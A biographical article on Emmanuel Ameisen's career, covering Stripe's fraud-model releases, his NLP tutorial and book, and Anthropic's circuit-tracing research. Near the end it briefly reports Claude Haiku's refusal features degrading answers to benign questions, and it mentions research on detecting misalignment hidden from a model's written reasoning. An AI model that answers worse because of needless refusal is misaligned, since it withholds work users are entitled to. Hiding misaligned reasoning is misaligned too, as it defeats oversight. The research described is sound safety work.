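# Emmanuel Ameisen: from applied machine learning to interpretability research at Anthropic

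## Education and career, from data science to Anthropic

Emmanuel Ameisen is a machine learning engineer and author who studies the internal workings of language models at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2026) introduced him in *What AI Can Teach Us About Being Human* as a researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team. Ameisen previously trained Claude, built fraud-detection models at the payments company Stripe, and led a program that prepared people for machine learning jobs. He also wrote a popular tutorial in 2018 and a book for O'Reilly Media.

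A language model is a neural network (a program whose behavior depends on very many adjustable numbers) trained to predict the next piece of text. It processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Fine-tuning is further training that shapes a trained model's behavior or skills. Interpretability is research into what a model computes internally and how that produces its output.

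Much of the record of Ameisen's career consists of short biographies on the websites of conferences, podcasts and publishers. Few are dated, and several share whole sentences, which suggests that Ameisen supplied the text. One biography, published by the conference organizer Data Council while Ameisen worked at Stripe, lists graduate degrees in artificial intelligence, computer engineering and management from three French schools. It also lists Ameisen's first jobs, at Local Motion, a startup in vehicle-fleet sharing, and at the car-sharing company Zipcar. At both, Ameisen built and deployed predictive analytics (models that forecast from past data). None of the biographies dates the degrees or these two jobs.

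### Insight Data Science

After working as a data scientist, Ameisen joined Insight Data Science, a company that helped people, many with PhDs, move into industry. In an interview for MLOps Community's *Continuous Deployment of Critical ML Applications* (2022), he explained that Insight's staff led participants, known as fellows, through applied projects, often in partnership with a company. The projects ranged from sorting customer-support emails to computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Fellows finished with a working application to show employers.

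Ameisen led the AI program, mentoring the fellows and overseeing a large number of small engineering projects. At first he thought every project was a special case, but after seeing enough of them he concluded that they tended to succeed and fail for the same reasons. Needless complexity was one of the most common faults. Fellows often believed that employers would want to see a newly invented model, but in Ameisen's experience employers hired people who could show a result, even if the method was simple. He attributed the habit partly to "resume-driven development" and partly to the fun of building complicated models, which he enjoyed too. He drew directly on these observations in the tutorial and the book.

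The biographies count this work differently. ZenML's *Emmanuel Ameisen*, a podcast guest page from March 2022, gives over 100 applied projects, and Data Council gives a similar figure. The episode page for TWIML AI's *Turning Ideas into ML Powered Products with Emmanuel Ameisen* (2020) counts over a hundred PhD fellows instead. In biographies from Ameisen's time at Anthropic, the figure is "hundreds of Fellows", both in TWIML AI's *Emmanuel Ameisen* and, in nearly identical words, in AI Council's *Emmanuel Ameisen*. The first two figures could easily describe the same work, if most fellows did one project each. The third is harder to reconcile with them, because Ameisen had already left Insight when the 2020 page appeared, so the total could no longer grow. Perhaps it includes fellows whom he advised without directing their projects. More than a hundred projects is the most common figure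 and probably the safest to use.

### Fraud models at Stripe

By February 2020, Ameisen was a machine learning engineer at Stripe, a payments processing company. MLOps Community listed him as a senior machine learning engineer in March 2022. *What I Learned From Tecton's apply() 2022 Conference*, an attendee's account of talks from that May, lists him as a staff machine learning engineer, the next rank up. He was probably promoted in the spring of 2022, though web pages like these often show outdated titles.

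Ameisen worked mainly on the model behind Stripe Radar, the product that allows or blocks each payment made through Stripe. In Stripe's *How we built it*, a colleague on the fraud team described how Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds. About one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones. In a million payments, that amounts to roughly 1,000 frauds and 999 good payments stopped by mistake, so even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. A slightly worse model does real damage, because each wrongly blocked payment loses a business a sale and annoys its customer.

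A fraud model also gets worse if nobody updates it. In his May 2022 talk, Ameisen described two causes. The first is drift. People who commit fraud keep looking for new methods, so a model trained today will be at least slightly out of date tomorrow. The second is a change in the business itself. When a company launches in a new country, the model begins to score payments unlike those in its training data. Retraining on recent data addresses both problems, but an improved model doesn't help until it is in use. Ameisen's rule of thumb was that building a good model is 90% data work and 10% modeling, and that having a good model is only 10% of the work of shipping it.

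Most teams Ameisen had known released a model once and left it alone. When somebody asked for a new version weeks or years later, the team would find that the training code no longer ran, and that nobody knew where the data was or had written down what counted as good enough to release. He compared such a system to a house that needs only small repairs if it is cleaned regularly, but after a year of neglect becomes a "haunted mansion" that the owner would rather burn down. His solution was to run the whole release process every week or two, so that only small things could break in between.

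That was impractical while people did the steps by hand, and Stripe had many steps. An engineer who had found a useful new input for the model first merged the experimental code into the production training code and trained a new version. The new model then scored millions of past charges in a set of expensive computing jobs, so that the engineer could compare it with the current one across different groups of users. Stripe acts on payments whose score passes a threshold, and large customers had their own thresholds, so the engineer had to work out new values for hundreds of businesses. Then the team ran the model in shadow mode, where it scored live payments alongside the current model and Stripe stored its predictions without acting on them. If these looked right, the team moved real traffic over gradually and watched the results for several weeks.

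Ameisen's team spent most of the year before the interview connecting and automating these steps, which he called unglamorous work. He said the team started from a privileged position because other groups at Stripe already maintained the computing infrastructure, the service that trains and runs models, and the system that calculates their inputs. The remaining work was the "glue" between these systems, including the step where a person looked at two curves and decided they seemed fine.

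To replace that judgment, the team had to write down what the business expected of a new model. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that a model blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of good payments it blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking a payment raises both, so a team can always catch more fraud by turning away more honest customers. Ameisen gave the example of a rule that prevents this by requiring a new model to improve recall while keeping the false-positive rate the same. Another rule limited how much the share of payments acted on in any one country could change from one model to the next.

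The checks ran on a schedule whether or not anyone planned a release. One job rebuilt the training data, perhaps weekly, and ran simple tests, such as whether the data was empty or had only one kind of label. Other jobs trained a model on that data, evaluated it, and compared it with the old model on particular slices, such as charges in France. Any failure raised an alert while the cause was still recent. Ameisen estimated that this adds perhaps 50% to the work of building a first model. In return, a whole team owns a process that keeps running after the person who built it leaves.

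Ameisen worried most about a failure that wouldn't show up in averages. A new model might perform well overall yet block every payment to every podcast company on Stripe, a group small enough for the team to miss. Those companies would then lose all their card income through Stripe. Four times during the project, he also decided not to fix a minor defect he had noticed, and each time it caused a serious problem about two months later. He admitted that this might have been bad luck, but he began fixing small defects when he found them.

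Adam Sroka, one of the interviewers, said that automating a critical system is frightening, and recalled that people in insurance had been unwilling to give up manual control. Ameisen replied that automation makes releases safer. When people run the process by hand, one colleague may remember a certain query and another why it matters, and if either is away the check may not happen. This is a good argument for automating checks that somebody has already thought of, but it is weaker against surprises. By Ameisen's own account, the team learned many of its checks while preparing to deploy, when it realized that it could not rule out some particular kind of damage. An automated release would catch the podcast case only if someone had written a test for slices of that size.

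His motto for the transition, "suggest before you automate", partly addresses the worry. For example, the software would first propose a threshold, and a person would accept or change it. The team would let the software set the value itself only after several rounds without a change. Even in the finished system, Stripe kept a person involved in deployment and in evaluating performance in production.

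The Org's *Emmanuel Ameisen*, a profile on a website of company organization charts, credits him with a 400% increase in release speed while he was a senior engineer, which taken literally means releases became five times as fast. This figure is uncertain because the profile gives no starting point or method of measurement, and neither the 2022 interview nor Stripe's article on Radar has a comparable number. The interview does support the claim that he worked on an overhaul of the release process, and TWIML AI's later biography credits him with leading the automation of both training and deployment.

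Stripe's article gives figures for a related change to Radar, which until mid-2022 combined a neural network with XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many decision trees. XGBoost was slow to retrain, but simply removing it would have reduced recall by 1.5%. The engineers replaced the pair with a single neural network split into parallel branches, which cut training time by more than 85%, to under two hours. They could now run an experiment several times in a working day, when before it would have run late into the night. Ameisen was at Stripe at the time, but the article does not mention him, so the redesign cannot be credited to him.

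### Anthropic

The Org is also the only source for when Ameisen joined Anthropic, which it lists as May 2023. That is consistent with his still being at Stripe in May 2022, but no better source confirms the month. He first worked on fine-tuning, which AI Council described as making models like Claude "more helpful, harmless and honest". According to a more recent O'Reilly Media biography, he trained Claude to be better at programming and at using tools, meaning outside software that a model can call on during a task. Ameisen confirmed in a 2025 interview for Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* that Anthropic released these models to customers.

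He then moved to the interpretability team, where he led work on tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer. No source gives a date for the move, but it came before March 2025, when the team published the resulting papers. His title was still research engineer that April, according to TWIML AI's *Exploring the "Biology" of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen* (2025).

One of the Latent Space hosts asked how an engineer could move into research so easily, and whether research wasn't the more valuable of the two. Ameisen disagreed with the premise, saying that having an idea is often the easier part and that the most productive people at Anthropic are those who can test an idea quickly and read the result correctly, which is largely engineering. He had made nearly the same point about fraud models three years earlier, when he told MLOps Community that the team that can try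 things and correct them fastest wins. He also told the Latent Space hosts that interpretability is easier to enter than most research fields, because it is young, has relatively few concepts to learn, and lends itself to useful experiments on freely available models that can run on a laptop.

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team's main aim had long been a complete account of how neural networks work, built up from interpretable components, but that over the past year the team had turned to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That includes detecting misaligned behavior that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning, and finding the causes of unwanted behavior after it happens. The update does not describe Ameisen's part in this work.

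## Tutorials and a book on applied machine learning

While leading Insight's AI program, Ameisen wrote tutorials that drew on the fellows' projects. The main one is *How to solve 90% of NLP problems*, which O'Reilly published on January 31, 2018. NLP, or natural language processing, means using computers to extract meaning from text. The 90% reflects Ameisen's point that the same few problems kept coming up at the companies Insight worked with, and is not a measurement. These problems included grouping customers, sorting feedback, and telling urgent support requests from routine ones. The tutorial shows how to approach them, starting with the simplest method that might work.

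### Sorting tweets about disasters

The example is a set of over 10,000 tweets from the data company CrowdFlower. The tweets came from searches for words such as "ablaze" and "quarantine", and contributors labeled each one as being about a real disaster or not. The task is to predict the label. The search terms are little help, because both kinds of tweets contain them. Ameisen suggested that police could use a program that does this to hear about emergencies without also receiving film reviews.

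Ameisen first removed links, usernames and stray characters from the text and put everything in lowercase, so that "Hello" and "HELLO" count as one word. He also kept some tweets out of training to use as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test tweets that a model labels correctly. Always guessing "irrelevant", the more common label, would give an accuracy of 57%.

A model needs numbers as its input. The simplest way to turn a tweet into numbers is a "bag of words", which counts how often each word appears and ignores the order of the words. The data contained about 20,000 different words, so each tweet became a list of 20,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ameisen gave these lists to logistic regression, a method that learns a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in a tweet, and converts the total into a probability. It scored 75.4%.

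Even if that was accurate enough, he wrote, "we should never ship a model without trying to understand it". He first looked at the model's mistakes and found that it missed real disasters proportionally more often than it raised false alarms. That might suit a service with few staff, but not one that has to respond to every emergency. Then he listed the words with the largest weights. Some made sense, such as "Hiroshima" and "massacre", but others were meaningless, such as "heyoo" and "x1392". The model was overfitting, which means that it had learned accidents of its training data that wouldn't help with new tweets.

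Ameisen next weighted the words by rarity, using a method called TF-IDF. The standard version multiplies a word's count by log(N/n), where N is the number of tweets and n is the number that contain the word. In a set of 10,000 tweets, a word found in ten of them gets about ten times the weight of a word found in half of them. Accuracy rose only to 76.2%, but the most important words looked much more relevant, and Ameisen said he would feel more comfortable using this model with customers. It isn't obvious why the change helped, since it favors rare words, and terms like "x1392" are presumably rare. The gain in accuracy might also be due to chance. Ameisen doesn't give the size of the test set, but if it held 2,000 tweets, the model classified only 16 more of them correctly.

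Both models learn about each word separately, so they cannot use a word that never appeared in training, even if a synonym did. Word2Vec addresses this by giving each word a vector, here a list of 300 numbers. It learns these from a huge amount of text, so that words used in similar contexts, such as "good" and "positive", get similar numbers. Ameisen took vectors that other researchers had already trained, averaged those of the words in each tweet, and ran logistic regression a third time, reaching 77.7% accuracy. However, the weights now applied to 300 numbers with no obvious meaning, so he could no longer use them to tell which words mattered. He called this "a harsh trade-off" for such a small gain.

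The last model was a convolutional neural network, which takes the word vectors in order and learns to recognize informative sequences. Unlike the earlier models, it can distinguish "Alex eats plants" from "Plants eat Alex". It had the best score, 79.5%. Ameisen left it to readers to inspect the model.

The simplest model therefore beat guessing by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 22.5 for the best model. This result comes from only one set of short texts, but it illustrates why Ameisen wanted people to try the simple method first.

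### How LIME explains a prediction

Ameisen used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to find out which words mattered to the word-vector model. LIME is a black-box explainer, which means it explains a prediction by changing the input and observing how the output changes, without looking inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), of the University of Washington, introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*

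To explain the label on one tweet, LIME makes many copies of the tweet with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits the results with a much simpler model that adds up a weight for each word, and those weights serve as the explanation. Suppose a classifier gives "Forest fire near the school" a 90% chance of being about a disaster. If deleting "fire" usually cuts this to about 40%, while deleting "school" changes almost nothing, then "fire" gets a large weight and "school" a tiny one.

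In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. Here f(z) is the original model's prediction for a copy, g(z) is the simple model's prediction, and π(z) is a number that is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original. Copies that are nearly intact therefore count the most. LIME also limits how many words can have a weight, because nobody can make sense of an explanation with hundreds of parts.

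The simple model only has to match the original one near a single example, which is much easier than matching it everywhere, but an explanation of one tweet may not apply to others. Ameisen couldn't examine thousands of tweets one by one, so he ran LIME on a representative sample and noted which words kept coming up as strong contributors. These words seemed more relevant than those from either earlier model. He also showed one tweet whose word contributions were harder to understand.

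*Introduction to local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME)*, written by the method's inventors and also published by O'Reilly, gives a good example of what accuracy can hide. It describes a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The model scored 92.4% on the test set, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 21.6% of the training examples but in only two of those about Christianity. The test set had the same pattern, so a model relying on it scored well there but would have done worse on text from anywhere else.

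The method has limits, some of which Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out. For images, LIME hides patches instead of deleting words, so it can't explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", because the color is in all the patches. A sum of weights may also match a complicated model poorly, even near one example, although LIME can measure how good the match is. The way Ameisen used LIME still requires a person to judge whether the words look sensible. That works for "heyoo", but the person could easily miss a plausible word that the model uses for a bad reason. LIME also doesn't show what happens between input and output, which Ameisen later researched at Anthropic.

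### From the tutorials to the book

In 2019 TOPBOTS, a site about business uses of AI, reprinted the NLP tutorial and three of Ameisen's other posts. One teaches reinforcement learning and grew out of a workshop he had attended in Beijing. Another argues that 2018 was a turning point for machine learning engineering, the job of building models and the software around them. He wrote the third, *How to deliver on Machine Learning projects*, with Adam Coates of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. It is a guide to what they called the "ML Engineering Loop". Ameisen's book has a similar loop, in which the engineer forms a hypothesis, changes the model, studies the errors, and starts again.

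A colleague at Insight had encouraged Ameisen to write about what he was learning there, and Mike Loukides of O'Reilly persuaded him to turn it into a book. O'Reilly published the 257-page *Building Machine Learning Powered Applications* in January 2020. According to the preface, it is mainly for people who can program and know some machine learning, but product managers and others can follow it if they skip the more detailed code. Ameisen already estimated that the model is often only a tenth of the work, and he noted that some courses teach machine learning by having students train a model on a dataset they are given. He told TWIML AI that training a model used to require a team of specialists, but that better tools and courses had made it easier than the rest of the process.

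The book has four parts. The first is about choosing an approach and deciding how to measure success, and the second is about building a complete but basic version and finding data for it. The third covers improving the model. According to millengustavo's chapter notes on *Building Machine Learning Powered Applications*, it repeats the tutorial's advice to look beyond accuracy and recommends LIME and a similar tool, SHAP. It also warns that a suspiciously useful input often means the answer has leaked into the data. The last part covers deployment and monitoring, including what the program should do when the model fails.

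### The writing assistant

Ameisen's running example is the ML Editor, a program that helps people write better questions for websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. In the first chapter, *From Product Goal to ML Framing*, he compares three ways to build it.

The most ambitious approach is a single model that takes a badly written question and returns a better one. Training it would require many pairs of original and professionally edited questions, which are rare and expensive to produce. Such models were also slow, and at the time people seldom used them on text longer than a paragraph.

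The simplest option uses no machine learning. A programmer consults style guides or an editor and writes rules about features such as sentence length, adverbs and question marks. In the book, Ameisen eventually takes a middle course, using the same features as inputs to a classifier that learns to separate high-scoring forum questions from low-scoring ones. Questions with votes are easy to find, and a simple classifier runs in less than a tenth of a second. The program can then identify which features the prediction depends on and turn them into writing advice.

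This is a neat solution to the shortage of data, but the quality of the advice depends on how well votes reflect the quality of the writing. If experienced users tend to write long questions and also get more votes, for example, the classifier will score long questions higher, and a beginner who adds three paragraphs may be no better off.

### When not to use machine learning

Ameisen advises against machine learning whenever a programmer could confidently write rules that do the job and maintain them without much trouble. His example is software for calculating taxes. The government has already written the rules, so a program that follows them would be better than a model that is usually right.

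If rules won't be enough, he still recommends doing the task by hand first. Monica Rogati, a data scientist Ameisen interviewed for the first chapter, gave an example from LinkedIn. An obvious way to recommend groups to users is to pick the most popular one with their employer's name in the title, but when her team looked at some examples, they found that one popular group for Oracle was "Oracle sucks!". At Jawbone, where customers typed in what they had eaten, labeling the 100 most common phrases by hand covered 80% of entries.

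Rogati also suggested testing a product with a crude baseline, such as predicting that users will repeat their last action. If the product would be useless with a model only slightly better than that, it's best to find out early. Ameisen similarly writes in the second chapter, *Create a Plan*, that more projects fail because a good model doesn't help the product than because the modeling is too difficult. He bases this on experience and gives no figures.

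He expanded on the point in November 2021, when he answered readers' questions for DataTalks.Club's *Building Machine Learning Powered Applications* (2021). Asked how to turn an idea into a product, he recommended building the first version with simple rules or with people doing the work. He said this often exposes a fundamental flaw in the idea. The next step is to decide whether machine learning is worth its "very high maintenance burden", and then whether it can do the task.

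For that last step, he advised setting the required performance in advance, based on what the business needs. A video site might decide that at least one of the three videos it recommends should be useful 80% of the time. He thought the most common mistake was starting with a technique and looking for a use. For example, a clothing website might add a language model to its search box because that would be "cool", when it should have started with the problem that customers were missing relevant categories.

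### The mlpowered name

Ameisen's online name, mlpowered, probably comes from the book's title. The 2018 tutorial lists him as @EmmanuelAmeisen on Twitter and Medium. By March 2022, ZenML's guest page had a short link to the book containing "mlpowered", and upcarta, a site that collects people's recommendations, has a post by @mlpowered from February 2023. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a website of the same name as the homepage for the book's code. None of these pages shows when the name changed. Ameisen was blogging before he wrote the book. Loukides first heard of him through articles on his blog, but doesn't name it.

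### Reception

Loukides praised the book in *Machine Learning and the Production Gap*. He argued that the difficulty of getting a model off a researcher's laptop and into a working product had replaced the lack of algorithms, computing power or skilled people as the biggest problem in machine learning. He knew of no other book that covered the whole process in practical terms. Loukides worked for the publisher and had talked Ameisen into writing the book, so he was hardly neutral. Some readers with no such connection were also enthusiastic. Dustin Coates, a product manager, told Ameisen on DataTalks.Club that his team had adopted the "do it manually first" rule almost at once, and that this alone would have made the book useful.

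The blogger vidyabhandary called *Building Machine Learning Powered Applications* "a bit frustrating to follow", with too much theory, too little code, and not much on deployment. The book's links led only to the front page of the companion code, so readers had to search for the right file among notebooks, a library for the ML Editor and a small web app.

Ameisen more or less conceded the complaint about deployment. He told a DataTalks.Club reader that the book discusses the trade-offs at a high level, and that anyone who wanted to learn about the infrastructure should probably read something more specialized. millengustavo's notes support this, showing chapters on whether to run a model on a server or on the user's device, how to catch bad inputs, and what to monitor. These chapters help a team make decisions but are much less useful for carrying them out, which is a real weakness in a book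 that Loukides recommended for getting models into production.

A later review, Talking to Computers' *Book Review*, asks whether the book is still relevant now that language models are widespread. The reviewer thought it had become more important to ask whether a product needs machine learning, because companies were adding AI in the belief that customers expected it. The reviewer also thought the advice to start with a simple baseline and plan for failures held up. The need for data had changed, since a team can now build a prototype with a language model before collecting any examples of its own. The reviewer concluded that the book was "due for a refresh" but still useful.

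The ML Editor has probably aged the most. Ameisen rejected the single-model approach because data was scarce and the models couldn't handle long text. The book's first chapter describes holding a conversation as an open research problem. General-purpose language models can now handle long text, hold a conversation, and rewrite a question on request. A team building the same product today could reasonably try the single-model approach, but it would still need a way to check whether the rewritten questions got better answers.

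In 2025, a Latent Space host mentioned the book and asked Ameisen if he had anything else to plug. He said he wanted to plug his new research paper and "unplug the book". He thought the book's advice "stands the test of time", but said it was for people who want to use a random forest to detect fraud, and that his research was now about some of the "deepest, weirdest things" in how models work.

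## Research at Anthropic on tracing how language models compute

While fine-tuning Claude, Ameisen followed interpretability from a distance, as a field with "fascinating, often beautiful papers". He told Latent Space that he switched because his fascination kept growing and he became more excited about understanding Anthropic's models as they improved. He described interpretability as longer-term and riskier research than fine-tuning.

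He explained the problem by comparing language models with the decision trees that a bank might once have used to detect fraud. An engineer can read a decision tree and see that it flags, for example, perfume purchases over $10,000. A trained language model is a huge set of numbers, and nothing indicates what any of them means. LIME, which appeared in Ameisen's 2018 tutorial, avoids this problem by treating the model as a black box, but at Anthropic he studied what happens inside the model.

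### Features

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Most layers have two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the information at each token separately, using many small units called neurons. In image models, researchers could often tell what a single neuron detected, such as curves. But most neurons in language models seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things.

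The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. As Ameisen pointed out, Claude has to represent every color, every city, and the streets in each city. It can do this by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Two neurons could represent five concepts this way, with the directions arranged like the spokes of a wheel. These directions are the features that interpretability researchers look for.

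The researchers find these features with dictionary learning. A second network learns to expand the model's activity into a much longer list of numbers and to rebuild the original activity from that list. Training penalizes the network for using many numbers at once, so only a few are active at any moment. Those few often match concepts that people recognize.

If a feature is real, changing it should change what the model does. Anthropic demonstrated this by finding a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and keeping it switched on. Ameisen recalled that when Claude was asked for two plus two, it would answer with four Golden Gate Bridges. The team had first labeled this feature, its most famous, as the bridge, but later realized that it was closer to awe at the bridge's beauty.

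Ameisen compared a list of active features to a bag of words, the method from his 2018 tutorial that ignores word order. Such a list shows which concepts came up but not how one led to another. His main project at Anthropic was to connect these concepts.

### Building an attribution graph

In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) described a method for tracing how language models compute, using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen is the first of 27 authors and one of eight core contributors, with Jack Lindsey, Adam Pearce, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Turner, Brian Chen, Craig Citro and Joshua Batson. The method's logic for connecting features is essentially that of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, an earlier paper from outside Anthropic by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda.

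The first step is to build a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for the original. The team trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to do the job of the MLPs using features. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Training minimizes

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + sparsity penalty

where the sum runs over the layers, y is the real MLP's output, and ŷ is the transcoder's imitation of it. The penalty grows as more features become active. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

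With the transcoder in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest ones. The figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder was less accurate, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's.

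A stand-in that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers make a corrected version for each prompt. They measure the stand-in's error at each layer and add back the difference. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns for that prompt. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original, though it may compute it differently.

The next step is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. It contains the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likeliest outputs, with arrows between them. The strength of the arrow from one feature to another is

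a × w

where a is how active the first feature is on this prompt and w is the strength of the connection. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. Because attention is fixed, a feature's total input is just the sum of the arrows pointing to it.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the team prunes the graph. It scores each node by its influence on the answer along every possible path, using

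B = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A is a table of all the arrow strengths, made positive and rescaled so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. A covers direct connections, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence leaves roughly one in ten nodes and one in 500 arrows. Researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by reading passages that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

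The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a feature inside the original and check whether the other features and the answer change as predicted. In one of the paper's examples, Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. Some estimate the sum, while another works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. When the team suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the estimate stayed intact but the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the paths were separate, but it couldn't reliably predict which wrong answer the model would give.

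The team also suppressed features across many prompts and compared the effects on other features with the influence scores from the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

### The Dallas example

Lindsey was first author of a companion paper applying the method to a range of behaviors in Haiku. Ameisen used its introductory example to explain circuit tracing on the Latent Space podcast. In that example, the model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Because the answer is a single token, the model cannot write down an intermediate step first.

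In the graph, features for "capital", "state" and "Dallas" activate a feature for "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate a feature for saying "Austin".

Vibhu Sapra, the guest host, suggested that the model might simply have memorized the sentence. Ameisen thought the Texas feature was evidence against this, but acknowledged it wasn't enough, since the model could recall the whole answer and represent Texas without using it. The researchers therefore replaced the Texas feature with one for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is strong evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital. It doesn't rule out that memory also contributes, because a strong enough change in the middle of a model could override a weaker path.

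### What the graphs miss

The Dallas example is one of the method's successes. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website of research summaries, the method gives a satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts. *Circuit Tracing* itself describes several ways the method fails.

The method's most serious limitation is that it holds attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph showed little more than that the model answered "B" because of a feature for text following "(B)". It didn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention. They write in the paper that this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

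Others on the team have since made progress with attention. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Haiku on 129 two-option questions. It answered all correctly, but when they added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with features for refusal to draw attention away from the right option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

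Error nodes are another gap, because they stand for whatever the transcoder failed to capture and researchers can't trace them back any further. In one test, a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, which sometimes matter most. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, researchers need to know why those features were inactive. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin".

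Each graph covers only one token on one prompt. In principle, researchers could learn how the model behaves on any prompt by reading the connections between features directly, but millions of features share a limited space, so features that are never active together can still appear strongly connected. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson were still studying this problem in a model with a single layer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*), which suggests that a general account of a model like Claude is a long way off.

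Finally, the stand-in may not work like the original. When the team made the same change to both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over subsequent layers. The tests on individual examples were also rough, because the researchers usually changed a group of features at once, tried this at different layers, and reported the layer where the effect was largest.

### Outside criticism

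In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that several interpretability methods, including the sparse networks used for dictionary learning, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They compare this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

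Circuit tracing is less exposed to this problem than methods that only describe a model, because it is hard to see how changing a meaningless feature could turn "Austin" into "Sacramento". But Méloux and colleagues include causal tests among the methods that can mislead, and reporting the layer with the largest effect is the kind of selection that produced the misleading result in the salmon study. A fairer test would run the same search on randomly chosen features and measure how often it produced an equally strong result.

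A more fundamental criticism is that researchers don't need learned features at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an image model, and Cammarata blames its confusing neurons on design flaws and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

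Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues supported it in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* with evidence that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. If the hypothesis holds up, researchers could study a model's own parts without worrying about error nodes or a stand-in that works differently from the original.

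Ameisen and colleagues had compared the two approaches in 2025. Transcoder features did better than neurons on all of their measures, though the researchers expected that graphs made from neurons would still yield "plenty of interesting insights". However, they ignored any neuron whose activity was below a threshold. The Goodfire researchers also looked at what each neuron does within a circuit, so the 2025 result doesn't settle the argument.

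Some researchers at Anthropic have moved in Goodfire's direction. Less than two weeks after Goodfire's paper, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. Past research mostly described neurons by what activates them, which would not have revealed this shared output.

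### Later papers and tools

Ameisen also helped other researchers use circuit tracing. In 2025, Anthropic worked with Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore attribution graphs, to release *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building them. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by Ameisen and Lindsey. It computes a graph, displays it in a browser, and lets the user set a feature to any value to see how the model's answer changes.

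Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later published replications and extensions of the work on Neuronpedia, with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Ameisen was one of 11 core contributors. Four of the participants, including Batson and Callum McDougall, had also co-written *Circuit Tracing*, so the replications weren't fully independent, but researchers at other organizations did use the method. Three other core contributors, Curt Tigges, Tom McGrath and Owen Lewis, later co-wrote Goodfire's 2026 paper in favor of neurons.

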